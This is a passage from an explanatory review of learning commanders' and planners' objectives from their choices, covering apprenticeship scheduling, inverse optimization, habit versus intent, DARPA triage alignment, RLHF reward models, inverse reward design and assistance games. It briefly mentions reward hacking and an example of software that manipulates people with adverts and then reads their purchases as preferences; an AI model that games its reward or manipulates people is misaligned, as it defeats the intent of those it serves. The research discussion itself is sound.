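The head start that the scheduler gave to a conventional search is part of a method called COVAS, short for Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling. It keeps an objective that someone has already stated. Gombolay and colleagues describe three stages:

1. The learned policy builds a complete schedule, one action at a time.
2. Before accepting an action, the software checks that it does not break certain constraints. In ship defence, for example, it rejects a decoy that would draw a missile into the ship. If an action fails the check, the software tries the next best one.
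3. A conventional solver starts from this schedule and searches for the best one under the stated objective.

A good starting plan helps because it lets the solver skip much of the search. Suppose the starting plan for a drone mission scores 66, with lower scores better. If a simplified calculation shows that all plans that send drone A north score at least 70, the solver can discard them without checking each one. It can also stop early and report how far the current plan could be from the best. The ship-defence solver could start from a schedule that left some missiles unopposed, because the objective penalized unfinished tasks.

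The full paper reports a speedup of up to 9.5 times. The shorter conference paper reports up to about ten times in its abstract, but only twice as fast in its introduction. The "up to" figures describe the most favourable case, so a navy should not expect a tenfold gain every time. The full paper also reports optimal solutions to problems twice as complex as those in the demonstrations.

Errors do less harm in COVAS than in inverse optimization. If the experts had bad habits, the COVAS solver starts from a worse plan and takes longer, but given enough time it still reaches the best plan under the stated objective. In inverse optimization, the same habits would change the weights and therefore which plan counts as best.

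### Biased prices and carrier decks

Felix Duvallet and Anthony Stentz instead used experts' choices to learn how to bias the prices in a market-based system for allocating tasks, so that the outcome would look more like an expert's allocation. In such a system, each robot bids its estimated cost for a task, and the lowest bidder gets it.

The separate legs of Mission 1 show how this could work. Flying north takes drone A 12 minutes and drone B 22, so A wins the northern site if the drones bid their flying times. The planner sent B there, and a surcharge of more than 10 minutes on A's bid would reproduce that choice. So would adding risk to the bids at any exchange rate r above 3.33 minutes per risk point, because A faces 3 more risk points in the north than B does. The surcharge works for this mission, but the software needs the exchange rate to assign drones when the risks or flying times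 change.

Aircraft carrier decks are a harder case, because crews must move, refuel and launch many aircraft in a small space. Bernard Michini worked on planning for these decks. Gombolay and colleagues also cite him and Jonathan How for a method that identifies the subgoals in an operator's demonstrations. Subgoals can explain choices that look inconsistent under one set of weights. For example, a drone operator might first get every drone out of a radar's range, however long that takes, then hurry to finish the search. An analyst who fitted one set of weights to the whole flight would get a compromise between the two phases.

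Another carrier-deck project, by Banerjee and colleagues in 2011, was closer to COVAS. Its software learned from a large set of solved scheduling problems to estimate the best score that any remaining plan could reach. COVAS instead learns from human plans and supplies a good plan to beat. According to Gombolay and colleagues, the main weakness of the earlier approach was the work needed to solve enough problems to train it.

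In earlier work with aviation operators, Sammut and colleagues trained an autopilot on pilots' demonstrations in 1992 and found that different pilots could fly the same planned route differently. They gave each pilot a separate model, much as a staff might fit a separate r for each planner. In 2011, Ramanujam and Balakrishnan trained a model on air traffic controllers' real decisions, and it accurately predicted which runways they would use. Both projects trained models to reproduce actions, as apprenticeship scheduling does.

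### What each yardstick can show

These studies measure success mainly by how closely the software matches plans it was not fitted to, how well it scores on a known objective, and whether users accept its recommendations. These measures would give different results for Mission 3 if the planner's choice there was the 8-minute slip considered earlier and the software proposed the better plan.

| Yardstick | Where researchers used it | What it would show about Mission 3 |
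|---|---|---|
| Match with held-out plans | Dow, Amazon | An error by the software |
| Score on a known objective | Missile-defence game | An improvement of 8 minutes |
| Acceptance by users | Labour ward | Depends on whether the planner sees the advantage |

Measuring how closely a method matches the planner's choices cannot show whether it improves on them, because the planner's choice counts as the correct answer. Any better plan scores lower than an exact copy. In the Amazon competition, software that found a faster and safer route than the driver's would have scored worse than software that copied the driver's detours.

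Judging plans by whether planners accept them gives more credit to alternatives, since a planner can approve a plan they would not have made. But they may approve it because it is good enough, they trust the software or they are busy. They may also reject a better plan because its advantage is hard to see. The unlabelled comparison suggested earlier would also depend on the planner recognizing a better plan.

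A known objective allows a direct comparison of the human's plan and the software's, because it scores both by a standard that neither supplied. That standard still has to be right. A scheduler that beats experts at *Strike Group Defender* has done better under the game's weights, but a captain who expects a second attack might value the remaining decoys much more than the game does.

When people have not agreed on an exchange rate, r, an organization can still check for improvement in two partial ways. It can count the cases where one plan is better at any sensible rate, such as a plan that takes 30 minutes with 10 risk points instead of 52 minutes with 11. It can also compare outcomes that everyone cares about. Dow, for example, could replay past weeks with the demand that actually arrived and count the shortages under the planners' schedules and the model's.

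### Operators of drone teams

None of the studies in this section tested inferred weights with people who plan for real drone teams. The ship-defence game included uncrewed aircraft among its decoys, but its players were choosing how to protect one ship. The multi-robot correction methods address the right kind of task, but were tested with simulated supervisors. DARPA's triage experiments involved human decision-makers, but their decisions were medical.

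The Dow study is probably the best guide to what a drone staff could expect, because its planners also had to balance several aims under hard constraints. It suggests that a few dozen plans can be enough to produce useful weights, but that some of those weights will be wrong in ways that only talking to a planner will reveal. Unlike the problem modeled in the Dow study, drone missions involve an opponent and risk estimates that may change within the hour.

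Collecting the data may be the easier part. The labour-ward simulation took a year to design and refine, but then recorded thousands of decisions in an afternoon of play. A similar simulation for drone teams could also record each mission's outcome, so a staff could compare its plans with the software's by time taken and drones lost.

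## Does the system learn the commander's intent or the commander's habits?

The rule "A goes south" matches all three recorded missions, while no single exchange rate r matches more than two. An analyst who picks the model that best predicts past plans would therefore choose the rule. The rule may even accurately describe how the planner works. But it ignores time and risk, so if the commander wants quick, safe searches, the rule would produce them only by luck.

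A *habit* here is a regularity in a planner's choices that does not serve the mission's purpose. In each of the three missions, sending A south was either faster or safer than the alternative, so the choice could have served a purpose. A fourth mission could distinguish intent from habit.

| Mission 4 | Minutes | Risk points |
|---|---|---|
| A north | 30 | 5 |
| A south | 45 | 9 |

Sending A south is now both slower and riskier, so sending A north scores better at every positive r, but the rule still predicts that A goes south.

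Testing on held-out plans does not expose the habit if the same planner made them. Suppose the planner sends A south in 100 new missions, and sending A north would have served the commander better in 15 of them. A rule that always sends A south would match all 100 plans, while the commander's true weights would match only 85.

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a similar choice in economics between summarizing past behaviour directly and estimating the preferences behind it. Summaries work when conditions resemble the past. But Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, with little variation, so past sales are a poor guide to what a tax cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated car owners' preferences and calculated that a lower tax on new cars and a higher fuel tax could raise revenue,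 cut emissions and leave most Danes better off. The calculation assumes that people chose cars according to their preferences. Inferring a commander's weights depends on the same kind of assumption, which fails when the commander acts out of habit.

We can add a habit to the score to see how much it can hide. Let h be the number of minutes by which the planner favours any plan that sends A south. A planner with h = 10 sends A south unless the northern plan is better by more than 10 minutes. Mission 1 then requires 6r + h ≥ 20, Mission 2 requires 3r ≤ 15 + h, and Mission 3 requires 4r ≤ 8 + h.

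| Pull toward A south, h (minutes) | Values of r that explain all three missions |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 3.2 | 2.8 only |
| 8 | 2 to 4 |
| 20 | 0 to 7 |

The stronger the habit, the less the choices reveal about r. With a pull of 20 minutes, even a planner who doesn't care about risk would have made the same three choices.

### Where habits come from

Many habits probably start as good decisions. Perhaps drone B's battery was once too small for the southern site, and the staff kept sending A there after engineers replaced the battery. Training can also create a habit if planners learned on exercises in which A always went south. Under time pressure, a planner may copy yesterday's plan and change only what no longer works.

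These causes may be detectable in the archive. A habit that dates from an old battery should be rarer among planners who joined after it was replaced. If the cause is time pressure, the habit should be most common on days when the staff had little time to plan.

Career risk is harder to detect. Suppose the commander would spend at most 2 minutes to avoid a risk point, but a lost drone leads to an inquiry and a late search does not. A planner who fears the inquiry may consistently plan as if r were 4. That planner's choices would all fit r = 4 perfectly, and Mission 4 would show nothing unusual because the planner would send A north. The inferred weight would therefore overstate how much time the commander is willing to spend to avoid risk.

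Earlier software can also create habits. Planners who anchor on its proposals produce plans that partly reflect the software's weights. A new system that learns from those plans may then learn those weights and treat them as the commander's.

### Why behaviour alone cannot separate wants from biases

An ambitious solution would be to let software work out the planner's habits and weights together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this is impossible without further assumptions, however much behaviour the software observes. Their argument has six steps:

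1. Behaviour depends on two unknowns. One is a reward function, which describes what the person wants. The other is a decision procedure, which turns those wants into actions and includes any biases.
2. Observation reveals only the behaviour. At best, the software learns what the person would do in every situation, and then watching has nothing more to teach it.
3. For any behaviour and any reward function, some decision procedure connects the two. For example, a procedure can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behaviour.
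4. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.
5. A preference for simple explanations (Occam's razor) does not solve the problem, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be.
6. The software therefore needs assumptions about what people want or how they reason, and it cannot get these from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call them *normative assumptions*.

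An analyst can reduce the ambiguity in r between 3.33 and 5 by watching a consistent planner in more varied missions. More missions need not help when the decision procedure is also unknown, because each new choice can count as evidence of either a want or a bias. The harm could also be large. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues showing that any policy the software adopts has, under some reward function, a shortfall at least half the largest possible.

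The claim about simplicity needs more explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation that fits also generates the behaviour, since one only has to apply the decision procedure to the reward function. So no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But anyone who has a program for the behaviour can turn it into a complete explanation with a few extra lines, and there are at least three ways to do so. For the planner who always sends A south, they are:

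| What the planner wants | How the planner decides |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Follows the rule "A goes south" |
| A in the south, for its own sake | Always picks the best plan |
| A in the north, for its own sake | Always picks the worst plan |

Every sensible explanation also has an opposite of about the same complexity. A planner who seems to want fast, safe missions and usually plans them could equally be one who wants slow, dangerous missions and usually fails to plan them. Reversing both the goals and the decision procedure leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program.

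Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. It would have to specify the strength of every bias, including why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgments about what is rational also vary between cultures, between individuals and even with the order of questions. Simplicity fails to pick out the reasonable explanation even if this conjecture is wrong, but if it is right, simplicity would favour the absurd ones.

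The length of a program depends on the programming language, so the results hold only under the mild condition that operations such as "pick the best" and "reverse the sign" are short in the chosen language. Armstrong and Mindermann also find that counting running time as well as length does not remove the problem.

Inverse optimization may still work. Its users already make normative assumptions when they choose a short list of features, forbid a negative weight on risk and treat planners' choices as nearly optimal. These assumptions rule out the planner who wants danger, but they come from the analyst, not the archive. They also don't determine how much of a planner's preference for sending A south is habit.

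The same framework applies to software that changes the behaviour it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from their purchases that they like the products. The purchases fit that conclusion, but they would also fit if the advertisements had overridden people's wants without changing them. The same ambiguity arises, in a milder form, when planning software's proposals steer its users.

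### Correcting for a known bias

People can often judge each other's mistakes fairly easily, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as evidence that people share normative assumptions. An analyst can use what colleagues know about a planner's mistakes. Suppose the staff know that one planner expects every flight to take 20% less time than it does. In Mission 1, this planner believed that sending A south would add 16 minutes, not 20, so the lower limit on r falls from 3.33 to 2.67.

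Correcting for the wrong bias can be worse than making no correction. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. Software that instead assumed the student overvalues immediate rewards might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and could delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

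*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes from a mathematical analysis that even a very mild error in the assumed model of behaviour can cause very large errors in the inferred reward function. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives exact conditions for how far real behaviour may depart from each standard model before the inferences go wrong. The damage is proportionate in the two-drone example, where a 20% error about time shifts the limit on r by 20%, but a model that allows a wider range of reward functions can go wrong in more ways.

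Some biases need their own mathematical treatment. People seem to discount the future *hyperbolically*, which can make them reverse a preference as a reward comes closer. For example, someone may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) is the first study of how much behaviour can reveal about the preferences of people who discount this way.

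A known bias can even make a person's preferences easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole whichever of two nearby rewards is larger, so the choice doesn't reveal which reward the person prefers. An optimist risks the hole to reach the larger one. Similarly, a drone planner known to underestimate radar could reveal which of two defended sites matters more by choosing to fly to it, while a cautious colleague would avoid both.

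### Learning the bias from data

Nobody has a full list of a planner's biases, so Shah and colleagues tried to learn them. They simulated 12 kinds of decision-maker moving around small grid worlds with rewards on some squares. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and others were overconfident or underconfident about where a step would take them. Half of the 12 also chose partly at random.

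A neural network learned how each decision-maker turned rewards into actions. In one version, the researchers trained it on 7,000 worlds where the rewards were known, then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. In the other, no rewards were known, so they started with a network that modelled an optimal decision-maker, then adjusted both the network and the rewards to fit the behaviour. They tested the inferred rewards by planning with them and measuring what share of the maximum possible true reward the plans earned.

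| Method | Share of the possible reward, average |
|---|---|
| Assume that people always choose the best action | 67.0% |
| Assume that people choose better actions more often | 79.7% |
| Learn the bias where rewards are known | 89.5% |
| Learn the bias and the rewards together, starting from an optimal model | 85–86% |
| The same, without the optimal starting point | 3% or less |

Learning the bias helped, but the neural network planned imprecisely. When the decision-maker was optimal, replacing the network with an exact planning calculation raised the result to 98.1%, from 86.9% and 86.2% for the two learned versions. With the exact calculation, the result was also at least 87.5% for every biased decision-maker who didn't choose partly at random, but only 8.7% for a decision-maker who was optimal apart from random errors. Shah and colleagues recommend a middle course between assuming a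 particular bias and learning everything from data.

In their other results, the method that best predicted an optimal decision-maker's actions in new worlds was a version without the optimal starting point. It predicted 72.4% of the actions correctly, but acting on the rewards it inferred earned 2.6% of what was possible. The exact calculation predicted 25.7% of the actions, partly because several actions were often equally good, and acting on its inferred rewards earned 98.1%. An analyst who chose a method by its predictive accuracy would therefore have chosen one of the worst for finding out what the decision-maker wanted.

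These were simulations, and they assumed that each decision-maker had the same bias in every world. Shah and colleagues point out that real people probably have different biases for different tasks. A planner's habits in routine surveys might therefore be of little use in predicting how the same planner handles a rescue.

*Inverse decision modelling* reverses the usual problem by fixing what the person should want and inferring the bias. In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) simulated doctors who order tests before making a diagnosis. Each test subtracts 1 point, a correct diagnosis adds 10 and a wrong one subtracts 36. Two of the simulated doctors diagnosed disease after two positive tests, when they should have waited for a third. One overestimated how much each test proved, and the other read the tests correctly but demanded too little evidence.

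Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning couldn't tell these doctors apart. It assumed both were rational, and so underestimated how much they minded wrong diagnoses. The true ratio of the penalty to the reward was −3.60, but it inferred −2.70 for one doctor and −2.60 for the other, and the gap between those estimates was well within the margin of error. With the costs and rewards fixed, the researchers' method identified which doctor had which bias. This matters because one doctor needs better information about the tests and the other needs a stricter standard of proof.

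A drone staff could do the same if the commander supplied r, but the diagnosis depends on the value supplied. With r = 4, the choices in Missions 1 and 2 were good, and explaining the choice in Mission 3 requires a pull toward the south of at least 8 minutes. With r = 2, the options in Mission 3 tie, and explaining the choice in Mission 1 requires a pull of at least 8 minutes. The apparent habit is the same size in both cases, but the evidence for it comes from a different mission. Rawat and Rust similarly explain that choices do not identify rewards, beliefs and attitudes to the future all at once, and that beliefs are easier to identify when the reward is known.

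### Missions that separate habit from intent

Mission 4 gives only a yes or no answer, but a series of exercises could measure the strength of the habit, h. If both plans carry equal risk, r drops out of the comparison, and the planner sends A south only if h is at least as large as the extra minutes. Suppose the planner sends A south when that adds 2 or 5 minutes, but north when going south would add 10. Then h is between 5 and 10 minutes, which, together with the three recorded missions, limits r to between 1.67 and 4.5. That range is wide, but without the exercises any r from 0 upwards might have fitted, given a strong enough habit.

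Analysts should run these exercises before choosing a fitting method that tolerates waste. The outperformance loss, for example, would not penalize sending A south in Mission 4, so it would hide the habit.

The staff can estimate from the exercises how strongly the planner favours the south, but not why. Drone A may have a camera that works better there. To check, the staff could swap the cameras and see whether the planner still chooses Drone A or switches to the drone that now has its camera. To test for career risk, they could run the same exercise with and without the prospect of an inquiry. If r falls from 4 to 2 when nobody will be blamed, that prospect probably explains the difference. The planner may also behave differently in an exercise than in a real operation.

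Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a comparable case in poker. Alice has a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think she will win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, from his confident manner, that his hand is even stronger. The two aims are opposites here, yet both explain the call. Watching Alice play when she knows Bob's cards could distinguish them, just as Mission 4 distinguishes between the rule and the weights. But interpreting even that game requires assumptions about how people reason, so no experiment removes the need for them entirely. Unlike a poker player, a planner usually has no reason to hide the answer, so asking why A always goes south may be the quickest test.

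### When the habit is right

The planner might answer that B loses radio contact in the southern valley. If so, the rule serves the mission and isn't a habit in the sense used here. The software had no feature for radio contact, so the rule appeared only as a pattern that minutes and risk didn't explain. Removing the rule would make plans look better by the software's measures, but it would lose drones.

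A serious objection to treating unexplained regularities as errors is that the person choosing may see things the analyst doesn't. The Amazon drivers' detours, for example, often reflected local knowledge. The economic models that Rawat and Rust survey even make this their standard assumption. Choices that look random to the analyst can then be the best ones given what the person knows.

Jarrett and colleagues found something similar in records of 1,737 patients from a study of Alzheimer's disease. They fixed the costs and benefits of ordering brain scans and estimated how optimistic the clinicians' beliefs appeared. On the model's scale, where 0 is neutral, optimism was 0.26 for patients as a whole. It was below 0.002 for women, for people over 75, and for carriers of a gene variant that raises the risk of the disease. The researchers note that these differences agree with medical knowledge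 about risk, though a simple audit might have reported them as inconsistent treatment. This agreement makes the pattern sensible, but it doesn't prove that the clinicians ordered the right scans.

A sound reason can also stop applying. If B gets a better radio, "A goes south" becomes a habit even though the planner's behaviour hasn't changed, and nobody could detect this from an archive that predates the new radio. A staff that keeps such a rule in its software should also record the reason, so that somebody can remove the rule when the reason no longer applies. Commander's intent similarly gives subordinates the reason for a plan.

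### Software built to copy a person

Some military projects try to reproduce how an individual makes decisions. Eugene Santos and colleagues applied inverse reinforcement learning to naval commanders' past behaviour in a naval warfare game, to recommend actions that the same commander might have taken. Such recommendations are useful to a busy commander, but they carry over the commander's habits unless somebody separates those habits from the commander's intent.

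*Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* (Chen, 2024) describes a more extreme project at China's National Defence University. Its "virtual commander" is supposed to mirror human commanders' experience, thought patterns and personality, including their flaws. It has supreme command in large computer war games involving all branches of the Chinese military. The researchers confine it to a laboratory because China forbids AI to lead its armed forces.

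A model that copies a commander's flaws makes sense in a war game. An officer training against a simulated opponent needs one that makes human mistakes, and a headquarters predicting a commander's next move has to account for the commander's habits. The same model would be a poor choice for planning real missions. COVAS avoids this problem because it optimizes a stated objective.

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has tested whether an algorithm that copies a person earns that person's trust. Its In the Moment program covers medical triage, where carers must decide whom to treat first. *Developing Algorithms That Make Decisions Aligned With Human Experts* (DARPA, 2022) explains that such situations often have no single right answer and that two experienced leaders may decide differently. DARPA (2022) planned to compare an algorithm given key attributes of a human decision-maker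 with a baseline that lacks them, and to include a human triage professional as a control. Turek (2024), in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, describes a score for how closely the algorithm matches the person, and a test of whether a closer match makes people more willing to delegate decisions to it.

Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* describes a system whose algorithms resemble inverse optimization in some ways. Large language models act as judges, and a regression model then produces the recommendation. The system can be adapted to an individual's style with a small number of examples.

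McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, present results for 64 military medical participants. The researchers measured four attributes:

- **Merit focus:** how far someone gives priority to patients according to their moral responsibility for the situation.
- **Affiliation focus:** how far someone gives priority to patients who are closer to their own military unit.
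- **Personal safety:** how far someone puts their own safety first when triage becomes dangerous.
- **Search or stay:** how far someone prefers looking for more casualties to treating the current ones.

Each participant then saw decisions by an AI set to match them, an AI set to differ from them and a baseline AI, and rated how much they trusted each. Participants tended to trust an AI more when it matched them more closely, but the correlation was only 0.22 when the AI was matched on one attribute and 0.23 on several, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in trust. When forced to choose, "delegators" picked the matched AI over the baseline in 85% of decisions. McVay and colleagues do not say on their slides whether "delegators" includes all 64 participants.

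The attributes also predicted what people did in a more realistic virtual-reality exercise, including the order in which they treated patients. The measurements therefore seem to capture something stable about a person, but that could be habits or deliberate values. In a British trial in the same program, according to Pathfinder International, participants learned that an AI had produced the responses only after they had said whether they would delegate decisions. Their answers therefore reflected their views of the decisions more than their feelings about AI.

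None of these measures tests whether the matched AI's choices were right. People tend to agree with decisions that resemble their own, including mistaken ones. A medic who habitually overlooks quiet patients might well trust an AI that overlooks them too.

International law also sets a standard for some of the attributes. Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention, which protects wounded and sick members of armed forces, states that "only urgent medical reasons will authorize priority in the order of treatment". It also forbids adverse distinctions based on nationality and similar criteria. Belonging to the medic's own unit is not a medical reason, and neither is a patient's responsibility for the attack. An AI matched to a medic with a strong affiliation focus could therefore win the medic's trust by reproducing a preference that the law does not allow.

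DARPA's premise that there is often no single right answer fits the other two attributes better. Whether to search for more casualties or stay with the current ones depends on facts nobody has at the time, and experienced medics can reasonably disagree. Developers should build the legal rule into the software as a constraint before fitting a medic's preferences, so that past choices influence only the decisions the law leaves open. Researchers could then compare how many simulated patients survive with the matched AI and with the baseline.

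## What does preference learning in AI alignment share with this problem?

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what people want. Much of it relies on *preference learning*, which, like inverse optimization, infers what people want from their choices. Its best-known use is in training language models, the programs behind AI chatbots. In the usual procedure, as *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes it, developers collect people's comparisons of the model's answers, fit a *reward model* that scores each answer, and train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. Developers call this *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

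### From comparisons to a reward model

A rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Reward models usually assume that raters follow the *Bradley-Terry model*, which statisticians have used since 1952. If R(y) is the reward of answer y, a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

P = exp(R(y₁)) / [exp(R(y₁)) + exp(R(y₂))].

This probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. It is 50% when they are equal and approaches 100% as y₁'s reward increases relative to the other.

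For two drone plans, this is the maximum-entropy formula from earlier, with the reward equal to −β times the score. In Mission 1, the planner sent A south, which scores 6r − 20 minutes better than sending A north. The table compares the probability of that choice with the inequality from exact inverse optimization.

| r | Advantage of A south (minutes) | Probability at β = 0.1 | Probability at β = 1 | Exact method |
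|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −8 | 31% | 0.03% | ruled out |
| 3 | −2 | 45% | 12% | ruled out |
| 4 | 4 | 60% | 98% | allowed |
| 6 | 16 | 83% | nearly 100% | allowed |

As β grows, the probabilities approach 0 and 1 and the formula turns into the inequality. At moderate β, a choice makes some values of r less likely without excluding any, so the formula can still be used when records contradict each other. But it can also produce extreme estimates. From Mission 1 alone, the most probable r is infinitely large, because a higher r always makes the choice more likely. Other choices or a prior are needed to keep the estimate finite.

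Developers fit the model by looking for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization with Active Learning* (Defresne, Mandi and Guns, 2025) does the same for the weights of a planning problem and shows how the resulting update relates to the preference perceptron. The Bradley-Terry rule multiplies the perceptron's change by the probability the model gave the rejected plan. When the planner corrected the proposal in Mission 2, software with r = 6 and β = 1 gave the rejected plan a probability of 95%, so it would make 95% of the perceptron's change. At r = 3 that probability is 0.2%, and the same choice would barely change the weights.

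### Seven weights and four billion parameters

Both problems require assuming a model of the person choosing, and in both, the choices only partly identify the reward. Both also tend to pool people who may disagree. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the standard formula treats all raters as sharing one underlying preference. Dixit and colleagues treated the planners at Dow the same way.

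The rewards take very different forms. The Dow model had seven weights, each attached to a concern that a planner could name and dispute. The reward models in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) were neural networks with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, which a rater can't inspect and dispute one by one. A planning model also has explicit constraints, so the solver never returns a flight beyond the drone's battery life. A reward model for answers has no such constraints and has to learn from examples that some answers are unacceptable.

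The two problems also differ in their evidence. AI developers have many comparisons from many people. *Hidden Consensus*, for example, cites PRISM, a study of preferences among 1,500 participants from 75 countries. A planning staff may have 70 plans made by a handful of people. Each plan can imply far more inequalities than a comparison does, but only if the planner would have noticed a better plan, whereas a rater has seen both answers.

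A staff also knows whose preferences it wants, because a commander answers for the mission. This is less clear for raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles: raters can extend the developers' own judgment, supply evidence about some fact, or have their own authority to decide how the system should behave. The role determines how to treat disagreement. If raters are there to express a community's standards, removing those who disagree with the developers defeats the purpose. The first role best fits a staff officer who plans on a commander's behalf, so it would be reasonable to give less weight to plans the commander would have rejected.

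### One formula for many kinds of evidence

Besides finished plans, a staff can infer objectives from planners' corrections to proposals, the missions they cancel, and the aims commanders state in words. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat all of these as approximately optimal choices under one underlying reward. For each kind of behaviour, the analyst specifies the options the person had and the plans that each option stands for. The probability that the person chooses an option is then proportional to exp(β × its expected reward).

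| What the person does | Assumed options | What the choice implies if the person never errs |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a plan | All permissible plans | No other plan is better |
| Improves a proposal | The proposal and the improved plan | The improved plan is at least as good |
| Halts a mission | Halting or continuing | Stopping there is at least as good as going on |
| Gives an instruction | All instructions the person might have given | Plans that fit it are, on average, at least as good as plans that fit any other |
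| Sets weights | All weights the person might have set | No other weights would have led to better plans in the missions they were meant for |

The first two rows are the strong and weak readings of a correction. The fourth row gives a way to use a statement of intent. Jeon and colleagues use the example instruction "Do not go into the water". A robot that never moves obeys it, but someone who wanted the robot to stay put would have said so. Similarly, a commander who writes that the loss of a drone is acceptable could have written that it is not, so low values of r become more probable.

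If the pieces of evidence are independent given the reward, the software can multiply their probabilities. Each kind of evidence can have its own β, so a hurried correction can count for less than a careful plan. In experiments by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the most informative kind of evidence while little was known about the reward, and comparisons became more useful later, for fine adjustments. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies the framework to teaching, choosing combinations of environments and kinds of feedback that reveal more about the reward.

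The weak point is the list of options, which the analyst usually has to guess. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a shopper who had no real chance to judge the cheaper of two packages. A robot that treats both packages as real options will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In the worst case, the error pushes the inferred reward towards the opposite of the true one. Suppose an order leaves a drone planner only the two riskiest plans, and the planner takes the safer of them. Software that treats every plan as available may infer that the planner prefers risk, because the chosen plan is the second-riskiest overall. The damage depends on the direction of the error, and the paper suggests that designers could deliberately err in the less harmful direction.

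### Stated weights as evidence

The last row of the table leads to *inverse reward design*, a method for cases where someone has already written down a reward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) calls such a reward a *proxy*, because what people want is too complex to write down exactly. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct a given reward, with a proven limit on the regret. The original *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) infers a range of possible true rewards from the proxy and the setting its designer had in mind, without further feedback.

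*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains the key assumption that designers tend to pick a proxy if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment. Suppose a staff officer tried out exchange rates on Missions 1 and 2, liked the plans that r = 4 produced, and put 4 in the manual. Any r between 3.33 and 5 would have produced the same plans. The 4 in the manual is therefore evidence only that the officer's true rate lies somewhere in that interval, which is the same evidence we would have if the officer had made the two plans by hand.

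This matters most for features that were absent from the earlier missions. Say the manual gives no weight to minutes flown over a town, because neither mission went near one. Ordinary software treats the missing weight as zero and will fly over a town to save a minute. Under inverse reward design, almost any weight for the town is compatible with the manual, so the software treats the value of that route as highly uncertain and plans to avoid it. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that the original experiments reduced *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designer didn't want. However, the software will also avoid new routes that are harmless.

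Designers may find it easier to set weights for one mission at a time. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets them do this and infers a single reward that accounts for all their settings. An officer might get the plans they want with r = 10 for Mission 1 and r = 1 for Mission 2. Averaging the two values gives 5.5, which gives the wrong plan for Mission 2. Treating each value as evidence about its own mission again puts r between 3.33 and 5.

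The method's inferences are only as reliable as its assumption about where the number came from. If the officer copied 4 from an older manual and never looked at the resulting plans, the number is weak evidence of anyone's preferences.

### Keeping the goal uncertain

In an *assistance game*, a person and a machine act in the same environment and share one reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The machine starts with a probability for each possible reward function, updates these probabilities as it observes the person, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

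Such a machine would defer to people entirely because it is uncertain about their preferences. Suppose the software assigns equal probability to r = 3.5 and r = 4.5 minutes per risk point, and a mission offers a choice between 12 more minutes and 3 more risk points. Whichever plan it picks has a 50% chance of being 1.5 minutes worse than the other, an expected loss of 0.75 minutes. Asking the planner is worthwhile if the interruption does less harm than that. If the choice is between 120 minutes and 30 points, the expected loss is 7.5 minutes, and asking is worth ten times as much. Software that became certain of r = 4.5 too early would stop deferring, because it would calculate no benefit from asking even if the planner's real rate were 3.5.

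*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what the machine can learn from an action depends on everything the person might have done instead. For example, the machine can learn much more from a planner's silence if the planner always objects to bad proposals than if the planner objects only on quiet days.

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only for toy problems, with around ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) scaled them up to building houses in the video game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The person can see a blueprint of the house, but the assistant can't. Both gain a point for each correct block and lose one for each wrong block. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm mostly learned to do nothing, because early in training its guesses tended to be wrong. AssistanceZero instead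 trains a network to predict the goal and the person's next actions, then uses these predictions to search for useful moves. With a simulated builder, its assistant built about 26% of the house, compared with about 3% for an assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper.

Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions to finish a house with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone. On average, they rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. The assistant could also generalize from corrections, removing similar blocks after a participant broke one or two wrong ones.

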